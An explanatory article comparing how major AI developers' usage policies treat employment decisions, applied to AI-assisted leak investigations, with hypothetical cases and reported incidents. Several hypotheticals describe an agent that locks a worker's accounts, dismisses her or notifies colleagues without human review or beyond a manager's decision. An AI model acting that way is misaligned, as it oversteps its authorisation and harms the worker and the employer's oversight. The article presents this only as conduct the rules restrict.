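# Employment as a high-risk use in AI developers' usage policies, and how the rules apply to AI-assisted leak investigations

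## Usage policies and AI-assisted leak investigations

A usage policy, which some developers call an acceptable use policy, is the contractual rules an AI developer sets for how people may use its model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish one that all users of their services must follow. Most of the rules cover plainly harmful conduct, such as fraud or weapons development, but some cover ordinary decisions that can lead to someone losing a job or a home. Developers generally allow AI in those decisions on the condition of human review, meaning that a person examines the model's output and can change it before it takes effect. They sometimes also require disclosure, meaning that someone tells the affected person that AI played a part.

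An employer runs a leak investigation to find out who passed internal information to outsiders. These rules are hard to apply to such an investigation because its nature changes as it proceeds. It begins as a document search, which resembles any other office use of AI, and it can end with a dismissal. In between, the employer may also gradually move into conduct profiling, which means combining records of a worker's messages, access and behaviour to assess or rate that worker.

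### Whom a usage policy binds

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "users", meaning anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. This includes people chatting in the Claude app, businesses that connect their own software to the model, companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider, and end users of other firms' products that contain Claude. The policy therefore also applies to an employer that runs its investigation through a vendor's security tool, if that tool runs on Claude.

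OpenAI's contracts lead to a similar result. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* sets out an agreement between OpenAI and a "Customer" and makes the usage policies part of it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November, likewise attach to whatever agreement the customer has signed. In a leak investigation, the customer is usually the employer, so the employer is the party that has promised to follow the rules.

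When a security analyst asks a model who leaked a memo, the analyst is the user and the worker under investigation is the person being asked about. The worker has no agreement with the developer about the investigation. Many workers use Claude or ChatGPT themselves, but that makes them users only for their own prompts. Any protection the policy gives the worker comes indirectly, through its limits on the employer, and a breach gives the worker no obvious claim against anyone under the policy itself.

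This is one large difference from a law, and the penalties are another. Anthropic may warn a user or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) provide for loss of access or "other penalties" and allow an appeal. As suppliers, both developers can penalize a customer, but neither can reinstate a dismissed worker or award compensation.

Both companies put the law above their own rules. OpenAI describes its rules as "no substitute for legal requirements", and Anthropic tells users to follow local law wherever it conflicts with the high-risk requirements or adds to them. Anthropic also prohibits using its products to break any applicable law, so an investigator who uses Claude to search messages unlawfully also breaches the contract with Anthropic. But an employer can comply fully with a usage policy and still dismiss someone unlawfully.

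Contracts also change faster than most statutes. OpenAI published its current wording on 21 October 2026. It explained in *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) that the previous version would apply until 20 November and that express permissions in existing agreements would continue. Anthropic's current policy dates from 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Anyone judging a past investigation needs to know when it took place and what the customer's own agreement contained, because the public web page may not show all the terms that applied.

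Usage policies also differ from the rules that shape a model's own behaviour. Developers train models to decline certain requests and add filters that can stop an output, but a model's response does not settle whether the policy permits the use. Anthropic warns that its real-time safeguards may block some outputs and that hitting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Although Anthropic does not spell this out, getting an answer does not establish compliance either, so an employer that receives a list of suspects from a model does not thereby have permission to act on it. Much of what the policy requires in employment concerns what people do with an output afterwards, which the model often cannot observe.

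### Prohibited, conditional and unrestricted uses

A usage policy prohibits some uses outright, even under careful supervision. OpenAI, for example, bans inferring people's emotions in the workplace unless there is a medical or safety need. Without such a need, a manager who uses an emotion-detecting tool breaks that rule even if they read and correct every output. The policy permits high-risk uses, which can seriously affect a person's life, only with safeguards, so an employer that skips the safeguards does not have permission. The remaining uses are subject only to the law and the general prohibitions. They include asking Claude to explain what an employment statute provides, without applying it to a particular person.

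The published documents don't follow this division exactly. Anthropic uses three headings, but only two match it. "Universal Usage Standards" covers the prohibitions and "High-risk Use Case Requirements" covers the safeguards. The third, "Additional Use Case Guidelines", adds duties for things like chatbots and products for minors. It also covers AI agents, which are models that can take steps by themselves, such as running searches and opening files, and it makes users responsible for what their agents do. Unrestricted uses have no heading.

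OpenAI writes almost all of its usage rules as bans. Its employment rule, which appears in a list of forbidden uses, prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". The rule therefore allows OpenAI's models to be used in employment decisions if a person reviews the action, but someone skimming the list could easily conclude that this use is banned altogether.

A single investigation can be subject to both a prohibition and a required safeguard, and meeting the safeguard does not lift the prohibition. If the search itself is a forbidden kind of surveillance, a thorough human review of the results does not make it acceptable. OpenAI can grant specific partners exceptions to its prohibitions case by case, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. An ordinary employer without such an arrangement in writing should assume that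 it has none.

AI developers' usage policies usually require safeguards for employment uses because employers have many legitimate reasons to use software to manage staff, but a bad output can take away someone's livelihood. When Anthropic added its high-risk requirements in 2024, it explained in *Updating our Usage Policy* that some decisions its products inform may have "significant consequences for individuals" and call for specialised expertise. A year later, its *Usage Policy update* listed employment among the uses with "public welfare and social equity implications".

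### How a leak investigation proceeds

In a hypothetical case, a news article quotes an internal memo from a firm with 3,000 staff. The firm's records show that 40 people had opened the memo. The firm, a customer of a model developer, asks an AI agent to find the source. The firm later dismisses one worker. The example leaves open whether that worker was the source, as real cases often do.

The work between the article and the dismissal falls into six stages. A firm may run some of them together or skip one.

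1. Matching the published text to internal files. The investigator gives the agent the article, and the agent looks for documents that contain the quoted words or the same facts. Keyword search can find a verbatim quotation. A language model is more useful where the journalist has paraphrased, because it can compare meaning as well as wording.
2. Listing who had access. The agent reads the logs for the matching file and returns the 40 names. The logs will miss a colleague who saw a printout, or someone who received a screenshot.
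3. Searching messages. The agent goes through email and workplace chat for contact with the journalist, discussion of the memo or odd timing. The firm has to choose here whether to search the messages of 40 people or of 3,000.
4. Ranking suspects. The agent weighs what it has found and puts some names above others. Its output now makes a claim about particular workers, where before it described files and logs.
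5. Recommending a sanction. The agent, or a person using its findings, proposes a disciplinary action: a warning, perhaps, or dismissal.
6. Imposing the sanction. A manager signs the letter, or in a more automated firm a system shuts off the worker's accounts.

Workplace records make the early stages of a leak investigation take less work. Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) notes that many organisations assume they will never identify a source, although the workplace is now "more heavily documented" than it used to be. But records narrow the list of suspects more easily than they identify the source, and a calculation for the invented firm shows how large the difference can be.

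If the source is certainly one of the 40 and nothing else separates them, each has a 2.5% chance of being the source. Suppose the message search looks for a suspicious pattern that 80% of leakers and 10% of innocent readers would show. (These rates are made up, and for a real search nobody is likely to know them.) On average, the search will flag 3.9 of the 39 innocent readers, and it has a 0.8 chance of flagging the source. The chance that a given flagged worker is the source is therefore about 0.8 / (0.8 + 3.9), or 17%.

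So the agent could be right to rank a flagged worker above an unflagged one, but a firm that dismissed on the flag alone would still pick the wrong person about five times in six. The error rate is higher if the source might be someone outside the 40. Stronger evidence than a pattern, such as a message addressed to the journalist with the memo attached, can make the identification far more reliable, but a ranked list looks much the same whichever kind of evidence it is based on.

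### Reported cases

The best-known account of AI-assisted leak investigations concerns OpenAI itself. In February 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about internal matters appears, OpenAI's security team gives the text to the system, which has access to company documents and staff Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files or channels containing the same information and shows who could open them, which points to possible sources of the leak.

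That description covers the matching and access stages. The system can evidently read messages too, but the account doesn't describe it ranking suspects by guilt or proposing a sanction. The Ukrainian ITC.ua news item *OpenAI запустила кастомний ChatGPT, який слідкує за листуванням працівників* adds that the tool considers context and so can trace a paraphrase. This would fit what language models are good at, but the detail is third-hand.

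The story rests on one unnamed source. Stephanie Palazzolo's headline in The Information attributes it to a "source" in the singular. The Decoder adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and guesses that the tool may be based on an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI engineers had presented. The case is useful mainly as an illustration of the technique, because even a fully confirmed account would be little evidence about compliance with a usage policy. OpenAI writes its policy for people who use its services under its terms, and it is doubtful that the company is its own customer in that sense.

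No confirmed case has surfaced in which AI traced a press leak and the employer then disciplined the person it pointed to, but some cases have some of those elements.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 after a leak investigation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, the investigation began after a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI alleged that they had mishandled sensitive information but did not specify what information or how, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

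The researchers dispute this. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they deny being the source for an article in The Information about OpenAI's less monitorable model designs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had itself brought in, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a 9 October note included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI replied that it had found a breach going beyond what the letter described and that its decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. None of these outlets reports any use of AI in the inquiry, and the public evidence does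 not support linking the February story to the October dismissals.

OpenAI has publicly credited AI with helping in an investigation that ended in an employee's dismissal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that the company found the device on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI says it used its models to understand the device and where it had come from, and that it identified the employee who had planted it. It dismissed him and referred the matter to the FBI, and federal prosecutors have charged him. The case involves alleged bugging rather than a leak to the press. There was also physical evidence, as security staff later found a bag holding the man's wallet, his identity card and a second recorder. OpenAI has not explained how much the models contributed.

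Meta appears to discipline leakers routinely, but there is no public evidence that it uses AI to trace them. IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers* quotes a July 2026 recording in which Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, tells staff that "we fine and fire leakers all the time". Meta has not commented publicly on the recording. The article also covers a lawsuit that is closer to conduct profiling, filed on 13 July by 26 current and former employees. They allege that Meta used AI systems to help decide whom to lay off and drew on activity-monitoring data and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. Meta has said that it never used data from a separate programme, which logged keystrokes and took screenshots on work laptops, for surveillance or performance tracking.

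## What Anthropic and OpenAI require for employment decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI both require human review when their models are used in employment decisions, but Anthropic's rule is longer and mostly stricter. It explicitly covers discipline, describes who may do the review and requires someone to tell the worker that AI was involved. OpenAI's rule targets employers that automate a serious step without human review.

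### Anthropic's current rule

The rule that Anthropic has applied since 12 November 2026 depends on the defined term "High-risk AI Recommendation", which means a recommendation that a user provides with the company's products in any of eleven "High-risk Areas". These areas range from medicine to public benefits, and employment is the seventh on the list.

Anthropic's employment entry covers recruitment, including screening, ranking, advancing, rejecting and hiring candidates. It also covers promotion, demotion, and changes to anyone's shifts, hours or pay. The last item, "evaluating a worker's performance or behavior, including through disciplining, suspending, or terminating a worker", is the important one for an investigation.

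The wording is slightly odd because it treats discipline as a way of evaluating someone, when employers usually evaluate first and discipline afterwards. But the word "including" suggests that an evaluation counts even if no sanction follows. On that reading, the entry covers a model that rates how well each member of staff keeps to a confidentiality rule, even if the model proposes no penalty. The entry mentions "ranking" only for job candidates, but it would be hard to rank workers by how suspiciously they have behaved without evaluating their behaviour. "Worker" is broader than "employee" and presumably includes contractors and agency staff, although Anthropic doesn't define it.

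The entry has no minimum level of seriousness, so it covers a recommendation to move one person's shift by an hour as well as a recommendation to dismiss them.

The requirements apply to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation". A team leader who pastes complaints into a personal Claude account and asks whether to issue a warning has the same duties as a human resources department with a company-wide contract. If an employer uses a vendor's tool that runs on Claude, the policy binds both companies but does not divide the duties between them. The employer will normally have to supply the reviewer, because the vendor cannot change decisions about the employer's staff. It is less clear which company should inform the worker, so the two would do well to settle that in their contract.

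Two of the three safeguards apply to employment, and the third covers only physical equipment. Under the first, which Anthropic calls "qualified human-in-the-loop", a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The review must happen before anyone gives the recommendation as advice to a person who might rely on it, or uses it to implement a decision. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in the relevant field, and holds a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. Managing staff rarely requires a licence, so reviewers will usually qualify through training or experience. Some places license private investigators, however, which could affect an outside firm that the employer hires. The reviewer remains responsible for whether the eventual decision is accurate and appropriate.

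The second safeguard is disclosure. When an employer bases a decision about a worker on a High-risk AI Recommendation, someone must clearly tell the worker that AI produced the recommendation. The disclosure need not name Anthropic, Claude or the particular model. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, but the policy sets no deadline or required form for the disclosure.

### What Anthropic excludes

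The requirements don't apply to work that is related to a High-risk AI Recommendation but does not actually provide one. Anthropic gives six examples and notes that others are possible:

- general information, such as an explanation of what a law provides, that the model does not apply to an individual's circumstances
- wellness content, such as education about sleep or stress
- help in understanding advice or a decision that a qualified person has already given, provided that the help does not amount to a further recommendation
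- drafts, summaries, research and analysis for internal use, unless they are the "ultimate" recommendation that someone delivers
- putting into effect what a person has already decided, or applying a fixed rule or formula that leaves the model no judgment to exercise about the individual
- business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual

A human resources department might rely on several of these examples in an ordinary week. It could ask Claude what notice periods the law sets, have it write the letter confirming a promotion that a manager has approved, and use it to forecast how many people a warehouse will need in December. The fourth example is the hardest to interpret, because nearly all analysis is internal and the word "ultimate" doesn't specify how far a piece of analysis can shape a decision before it becomes the recommendation. Most arguments about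 a leak investigation will be over this example.

A narrower exemption also covers favourable decisions. Where the law permits, users may skip the human review before paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, or granting or continuing a public benefit. The result has to be wholly favourable, so a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify. None of these four decisions concerns employment, so an employer can't let Claude approve pay rises without review, even though they favour the worker. A recommendation to clear a worker of misconduct needs a reviewer too.

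### How Anthropic's rule developed

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, lists the current text as the fifth version. The earlier four took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024 and 15 September 2025. An employer's duties in an internal investigation changed considerably over that period but did not become steadily stricter.

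Anthropic's employment rule began as a prohibition. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from "making automated decisions about the employability of individuals or other employment determinations". A dismissal is an employment determination on any ordinary reading, so a firm whose software dismissed whichever suspect Claude ranked first would have broken the rule. But the policy did not define "automated". A manager who read Claude's account of the evidence and then made up their own mind had a good argument that the decision wasn't automated, and in that case the policy set no conditions on how they decided. The policy did require human review and disclosure, but only for businesses giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice.

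In June 2024 Anthropic replaced the ban with conditions. Employment and housing shared a high-risk category that covered résumé screening, hiring tools and, again, "other employment determinations". A qualified professional in the field had to review decisions, including "decisions made about an individual", before they became final. An employer could now have Claude propose a dismissal if a professional checked it, but a manager with no relevant expertise could no longer act on Claude's advice alone, which the 2023 wording had arguably allowed. The review requirement applied whether or not the worker ever saw what the model had written.

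The 2024 disclosure rule helped the worker much less, because it required the business to inform "your customers or end users", and a worker under investigation is usually neither. The end user is the analyst, who already knows that AI is involved.

It was somewhat unclear which uses the 2024 requirements covered. Anthropic's announcement referred to "integrations of our API", meaning software that a business connects to the model, which would exclude an analyst typing into the Claude app. The policy itself defined integrations as any use cases involving the company's products and services. The broader definition is the safer guide because customers had to follow the policy. Anyone judging an investigation from 2025 should consult the version of 26 June 2024, which was in force for almost fifteen months, as well as the one it replaced.

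The 2025 version took away much of this protection, at least for workers. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the high-risk requirements apply "specifically when models' outputs are consumer-facing" and not to dealings between businesses. It described this as a clarification, made because more enterprises were using Claude. An internal investigation fits neither description. The worker is not another business or a customer of the employer, and the security team's report on a suspect is not consumer-facing in any normal sense, because only colleagues read it. The most natural reading is that from 15 September 2025 an employer could dismiss someone on Claude's recommendation without a qualified review and still comply with the high-risk requirements, although the policy's prohibitions, including those on surveillance, continued to apply.

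The disclosure rule of that period, as ConductAtlas quotes it, applied when a business presented outputs "directly to individuals or consumers". "Individuals" ought to mean more than "consumers", so an employer that gave a worker findings written by Claude might have had to disclose that Claude wrote them. But the rule also required the disclosure at the start of "each session", which suits a chatbot much better than a disciplinary meeting, and it did not help a worker who was dismissed without seeing any output.

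The 2026 version drops the consumer-facing limit on the disclosure duty. An employer must now make the disclosure to anyone who is "the subject of a decision" based on the recommendation, even if only the security team sees the recommendation. The 2026 version also lists disciplining, suspending and terminating, which the 2023 and June 2024 versions covered only with the phrase "other employment determinations".

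### Whether the 2026 change was a clarification

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as "intended to clarify existing rules". It also describes the changes to the high-risk requirements as clarifications, giving health and finance as examples. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for the German site KIberblick, adds that in Anthropic's view most of the new text reflects what the company was already enforcing.

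Commentators differ on whether they present the high-risk requirements as new. Rijo writes that decisions about jobs "still" need a qualified reviewer and that the affected person must still be told. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, says Anthropic "now requires" both. Rijo's wording fits a business that shows Claude's output to consumers, which already had these duties. The note's wording is closer for an internal disciplinary case, because Anthropic had announced only a year earlier that the requirements were for consumer-facing outputs. Anthropic did say "most", so its statement leaves room for this to be a real change.

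Someone who was dismissed in, say, March 2026 can't assume that the current duties applied then. Anthropic provides no transitional rule for investigations that were under way on 12 November. But the review has to happen before anyone implements a decision based on the recommendation, so an employer that dismissed a worker on 13 November probably had to meet the new requirements even if Claude had finished its analysis in October.

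Cornelißen points out that, whatever Anthropic enforced in the past, the duty is now in the policy's text, and a client or the company's own legal department can hold a team that builds products on Claude to it. The same applies to employers.

### OpenAI's current rule

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has banned the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Employment is one of twelve areas listed after "such as", so the rule may cover others too. It applies to actions, decisions, transactions, submissions and "other steps" that "materially affect a person's rights, safety ...".

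An employer breaks this rule only if it automates a material step and nobody reviews it. Dismissal and suspension without pay are clearly material. A first written warning is harder to classify, and the answer could reasonably depend on whether it only adds a note to the employee's file or is the first of three that lead to dismissal.

OpenAI's rule does not regulate a model's recommendation by itself. If ChatGPT recommends dismissing someone and a manager considers the evidence and dismisses them, the employer has not automated the action, and the rule requires nothing more. Under Anthropic's policy, the manager would also need to be qualified, and the worker would have to be told that AI was used.

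OpenAI does not explain what counts as human review. Its rule does not require the reviewer to know anything about employment or to have the power to overrule the model. Suppose a manager approves twenty suspensions in one click without opening any of the files. A critic could fairly argue that no human reviewed anything, but would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "review". Under Anthropic's policy, the critic could point to the word "meaningfully".

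The rule also contains no duty to tell the worker about the AI and no list of excluded uses.

### From "decisions" to "actions"

The previous wording, from October 2025, barred the automation of "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", immediately followed by the list of areas. The 2026 version changes "decisions" to "actions" and adds an explanation of what "actions" includes. In its changelog, OpenAI describes this as clarifying the requirements for high-stakes uses.

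The change makes little difference for a model that only writes text, because a person has to act on the text before anything happens to the worker. It matters more for an agent with access to the employer's systems. Such an agent might conclude from download records that a worker has probably copied confidential files, then immediately lock her accounts, cancel her building pass and send a report to human resources. Under the old wording, the employer could argue that nobody had yet made a decision about her job and that the lock was a precaution while people investigated. That defence is much weaker now because a lock is an action. The remaining question is whether the lock materially affects her. It probably does if it keeps her from working for a week, but it may not if it lasts only an hour.

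The other new words could also apply to an investigation. An agent makes a submission when it files a report about a worker with a regulator, and a transaction when it instructs the payroll system to withhold her bonus.

OpenAI's rule has no exception for emergencies, which could slow a security team that believes a leak is in progress. The team can avoid much of this problem by having the agent restrict the files for everyone and alert a person, who then decides whether to lock anyone out.

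It is less clear how the rule applies once a manager has approved a sanction. Suppose the manager approves a suspension and leaves the agent to carry it out, and the agent stops the worker's pay, removes her from a project and notifies her team. The rule doesn't specify whether the one approval covers all three actions. A cautious employer would show the manager the full list of steps beforehand. Anthropic's policy is more permissive here because it doesn't apply to carrying out a decision that a person has already made. But if the agent itself chose to notify the team, it would have gone beyond the manager's decision, and the exclusion might not cover that step.

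### A stricter clause in OpenAI's terms

Some of OpenAI's terms are stricter than its usage policy. They prohibit using any output relating to a person for a purpose that could have "a legal or material impact on that person", such as employment decisions. The clause has no exception for human review. Read literally, it bars an employer from using ChatGPT's assessment of a worker in a disciplinary case even if a careful, qualified manager makes the decision.

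This clause is hard to reconcile with a usage policy that allows such uses after review, unless the two documents are meant for different customers. OpenAI has more than one set of terms, so an employer needs to check whether the agreement that governs its account includes the clause. This is especially important if an investigator has used a personal account, because the terms the employer negotiated may not cover it.

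### The two rules compared

A firm that uses both developers' models in one investigation has to follow both sets of rules. A process that meets Anthropic's requirements will usually meet OpenAI's usage policy too, except perhaps where an agent takes further steps after a person has made the decision. A process that meets OpenAI's policy may not meet Anthropic's requirements, because OpenAI doesn't require a qualified reviewer or require the employer to tell the worker anything.

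| | Anthropic, since 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, since 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model's recommendation in a listed area, however minor | An automated step that materially affects a person in a sensitive area |
| Reviewer | Someone with relevant training or experience, any licence the law requires, and authority to change the recommendation | A human, with no stated qualifications or authority |
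| Disclosure to the worker | Yes, if the employer bases a decision on the recommendation; no need to name the model | No duty |
| Exclusions | Six examples of related work, including internal analysis and carrying out a person's decision; the exemption for favourable decisions does not extend to employment | None listed, though OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners |
| Mention of discipline | Names disciplining, suspending and terminating a worker | No mention; the rule applies if the sanction materially affects the worker |

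## What other developers' terms require

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and Mistral also publish rules for their AI services, but none expressly requires an employer to tell a worker that AI contributed to a decision about them. The rules differ widely on human oversight. Google and xAI restrict automated decisions. Microsoft and Amazon require oversight of uses that could seriously affect someone. Meta and Mistral mostly forbid unlawful or discriminatory conduct.

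### Google and xAI: automated decisions

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, prohibits automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains". Employment is the first domain it lists. The rule doesn't cover favourable decisions or, presumably, decisions that a person makes after reading a model's output. Google doesn't define "supervision", which may be a weaker requirement than "review". Someone who watches an automated process and can stop it is supervising it, even if they never review an individual worker's case. The policy doesn't mention notifying the worker.

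An older version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions in areas such as employment, with no exception for supervised ones. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update didn't introduce new policies or change enforcement, which suggests that it never meant to ban supervised decisions. But the old wording remains in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a separate set of models, so an employer can't assume that the same rule applies to every Google model.

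xAI, which makes Grok, now publishes its acceptable use policy under the company name SpaceXSI (2026). The current version took effect on 14 August. It forbids "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect someone's safety, rights or well-being, and gives employment as an example. It has no exception for human review, so a lot depends on what "automated" means, as it did under Anthropic's 2023 ban. If software decides while a manager only monitors it, Google's rule may allow the decision, but xAI's does not.

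xAI lists this ban among ways of "not complying with laws or regulations", but that heading is a poor guide to what the ban covers. The same list includes offering the service in a region where xAI doesn't offer it, which need not be illegal. This weakens any employer's argument that the ban covers only automated decisions that are already illegal.

xAI also prohibits misleading others or "not being transparent regarding your use of AI". Its examples are phishing, fake accounts and passing off one company's service as another's, so it seems to be aimed at deception. An employer that falsely told a dismissed worker that no AI was involved would probably break this rule. An employer that simply didn't mention the AI would have a better defence.

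### Microsoft and Amazon: consequential uses

Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* (version 2.0, 1 April 2025) forbids decisions and actions "without appropriate human oversight" in applications that may have a consequential impact on a person's legal position, financial position or "employment opportunities", among other things. The code covers autonomous applications and those with "varying levels of human intervention". A firm therefore can't avoid the rule just by having a manager sign the dismissal letter, because the oversight must also be appropriate.

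The code also requires customers who build agents to give people the means to monitor what the agent does, detect anomalies and intervene, especially for sensitive or irreversible steps. They must document the agent's capabilities and limits as well.

Microsoft's disclosure rule is harder to apply to a dismissal. Customers must disclose AI-generated decisions so that users are unlikely to mistake them for human decisions or be able to pass them off as such. The worker is not the user here either, so the employer has no clear duty to tell her anything. But an employer that presented the software's decision as a manager's would be doing what the rule is meant to prevent.

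Microsoft's code also bans predictive profiling that would lead to unfair or unfavourable treatment, even with human oversight. Scoring employees on how likely they are to leak something next year looks like predictive profiling, but listing who opened a memo last week does not.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), last updated its Responsible AI Policy on 13 January 2025. The policy has a rule for "consequential decisions", such as decisions to hire or terminate employees. The customer must evaluate the risks of its particular use and put in place appropriate human oversight, testing and other safeguards, so a manager's careful review of the results doesn't replace testing the tool.

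Amazon says consequential decisions include those that affect a person's fundamental rights, health or safety, but it doesn't mention warnings or suspensions. A short paid suspension might not qualify. The policy doesn't require anyone to inform the worker, but customers agree to give AWS information about their intended uses and compliance on request. An employer would be wise to put its risk evaluation in writing before the investigation begins.

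### Meta and Mistral: unlawful or discriminatory conduct

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a family of models released in April 2025, forbids discrimination "or other unlawful or harmful conduct in the provision of employment" and of employment benefits. Meta used the same clause for Llama 3. The clause does not require human oversight or disclosure to the worker, and it applies whether or not a person made the decision. "Harmful" is the hardest word to interpret, since any dismissal harms the worker. Meta can hardly have meant to ban every dismissal, so the clause probably covers only harm that involves some kind of wrongdoing.

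Meta also offers models through a hosted service under separate Model API terms, which it last updated on 5 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The Llama clause may not apply to employers that use this service, so they should check those terms.

The usage policy of Mistral AI, a French developer, dated 28 November 2025, does not mention employment decisions, human review or notice to workers. It prohibits illegal activity, the promotion of discrimination and content that invades privacy. Mistral issued a newer edition on 11 June 2026. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) records changes in that edition to a product name, how to report violations and the wording on Mistral's response time, but none about employment.

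| Developer | Date of document | Employment | Trigger | Human oversight | Telling the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 17 December 2024 | Named | Automated decision that materially harms a person's rights | Supervision | No mention |
| xAI | 14 August 2026 | Named | High-stakes automated decision | No exception for decisions with oversight | General transparency rule only |
| Microsoft | 1 April 2025 | "Employment opportunities" named | Application that may have a consequential impact | Appropriate oversight | Must not mislead users; no mention of the worker |
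| Amazon | 13 January 2025 | Hiring and termination named | Consequential decision | Appropriate oversight, plus risk evaluation and testing | No mention |
| Meta (Llama 4) | April 2025 | Named | Discriminatory, unlawful or harmful conduct | Not in the employment clause | Not in the employment clause |
| Mistral | 28 November 2025; newer edition 11 June 2026 | Not named | Illegal activity, promotion of discrimination or invasion of privacy | No mention | No mention |

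### One dismissal under several policies

The hypothetical firm that dismissed a worker over a leaked memo could have broken some of these policies while complying with others. For example, the agent might have concluded that she was the source, closed her accounts and emailed the dismissal letter while the head of security watched a dashboard with a stop button but didn't look into her case.

If the agent runs on Grok, the firm has breached xAI's policy, because software made a high-stakes decision about someone's employment. The firm could argue under Google's policy that the head of security supervised the process. Microsoft and Amazon require appropriate oversight, and a stop button is probably not enough when nobody has examined the evidence. The firm has probably complied with the Llama clause if the dismissal was lawful and not discriminatory. Mistral's policy doesn't require human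 involvement.

Suppose the agent only recommends dismissal. A manager reads the messages and access logs, agrees and signs the dismissal letter, but the firm never tested the agent and doesn't tell the worker it was used. The firm has probably complied with Google's and xAI's rules on automated decisions, because a person made the decision. If the firm obtained the model through AWS, it has breached Amazon's policy by skipping the risk evaluation and testing. If that model was Claude, the firm has also breached Anthropic's policy by not telling the worker.

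### Finding the terms that govern a tool

Many employers will never sign a contract with a model developer. They buy a human resources or security product that has a model inside it, or rent a model from a cloud provider, and the product's name may give no hint of whose rules apply. The employer can work this out in five steps:

1. Ask the vendor which model each feature uses, who developed it, which company hosts it and whether the vendor can switch models without notice. One product may use different models for searching messages and for writing recommendations.
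2. Read the contract with the vendor, including any documents it incorporates by link. A vendor may pass on a developer's entire usage policy in a single sentence.
3. Read the host's own AI rules. Amazon's policy covers other companies' models that AWS provides. Microsoft's code covers its Azure OpenAI Service, so an employer that gets an OpenAI model there can't rely on reading OpenAI's policy alone.
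4. Check how far the developer's policy extends. Anthropic's applies to Claude in cloud services and in other firms' products. Google's applies to the products and services that refer to it. Mistral's does not apply to products on a partner's or customer's infrastructure.
5. Save a dated copy of each document. xAI's *Terms of Service* for enterprises have required customers to follow the acceptable use policy as xAI updates it. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), by contrast, let a customer object to a change that seriously disadvantages it and keep the earlier terms for up to a year, so two Mistral customers could be under different terms on the same day.

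Two sets of terms will often apply. For example, under Microsoft's model-specific terms for Foundry, a service that offers models from several developers, an employer that uses Grok must follow xAI's acceptable use policy as well as the employer's own agreement with Microsoft. xAI has the right to enforce its policy directly.

An employer can normally satisfy two sets of restrictions by following the stricter rule on each point, so the two rarely conflict. An employer using Grok on Foundry has to give the tool appropriate oversight, as Microsoft requires, and have a person make the decision, as xAI requires. It can't use a permission in one document to get around a prohibition in the other.

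The extra terms may also contain restrictions unrelated to employment. Under the Foundry terms, a company with its principal place of business in the European Union may not use the service to access multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. The restriction exempts end users of a product that another customer has built with those models. A German employer could therefore breach the terms by building its own investigation agent on such a model, but not by using an agent that a vendor had built on one.

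An employer's obligations can also depend on how it obtains a developer's model. Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in effect since 28 May, a customer that obtains a model through a cloud provider has contracts with both companies and must comply with both. Mistral's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating whether the output is accurate and suitable for its use. They also prohibit presenting the output as human work, so an investigator couldn't give a disciplinary panel a report written by the model and claim it as their own.

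### Models on an employer's own machines

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. This appeals to employers investigating a leak because staff messages never have to leave the firm. An employer that runs the model itself has no account with the developer and usually accepts only a licence, which sets the conditions for using the weights.

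The developer can put rules about employment in that licence. For example, Llama's acceptable use policy still applies when an employer runs the model on its own servers. A developer could also require human review or disclosure. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, so such a condition may bind only those who have accepted the licence as a contract.

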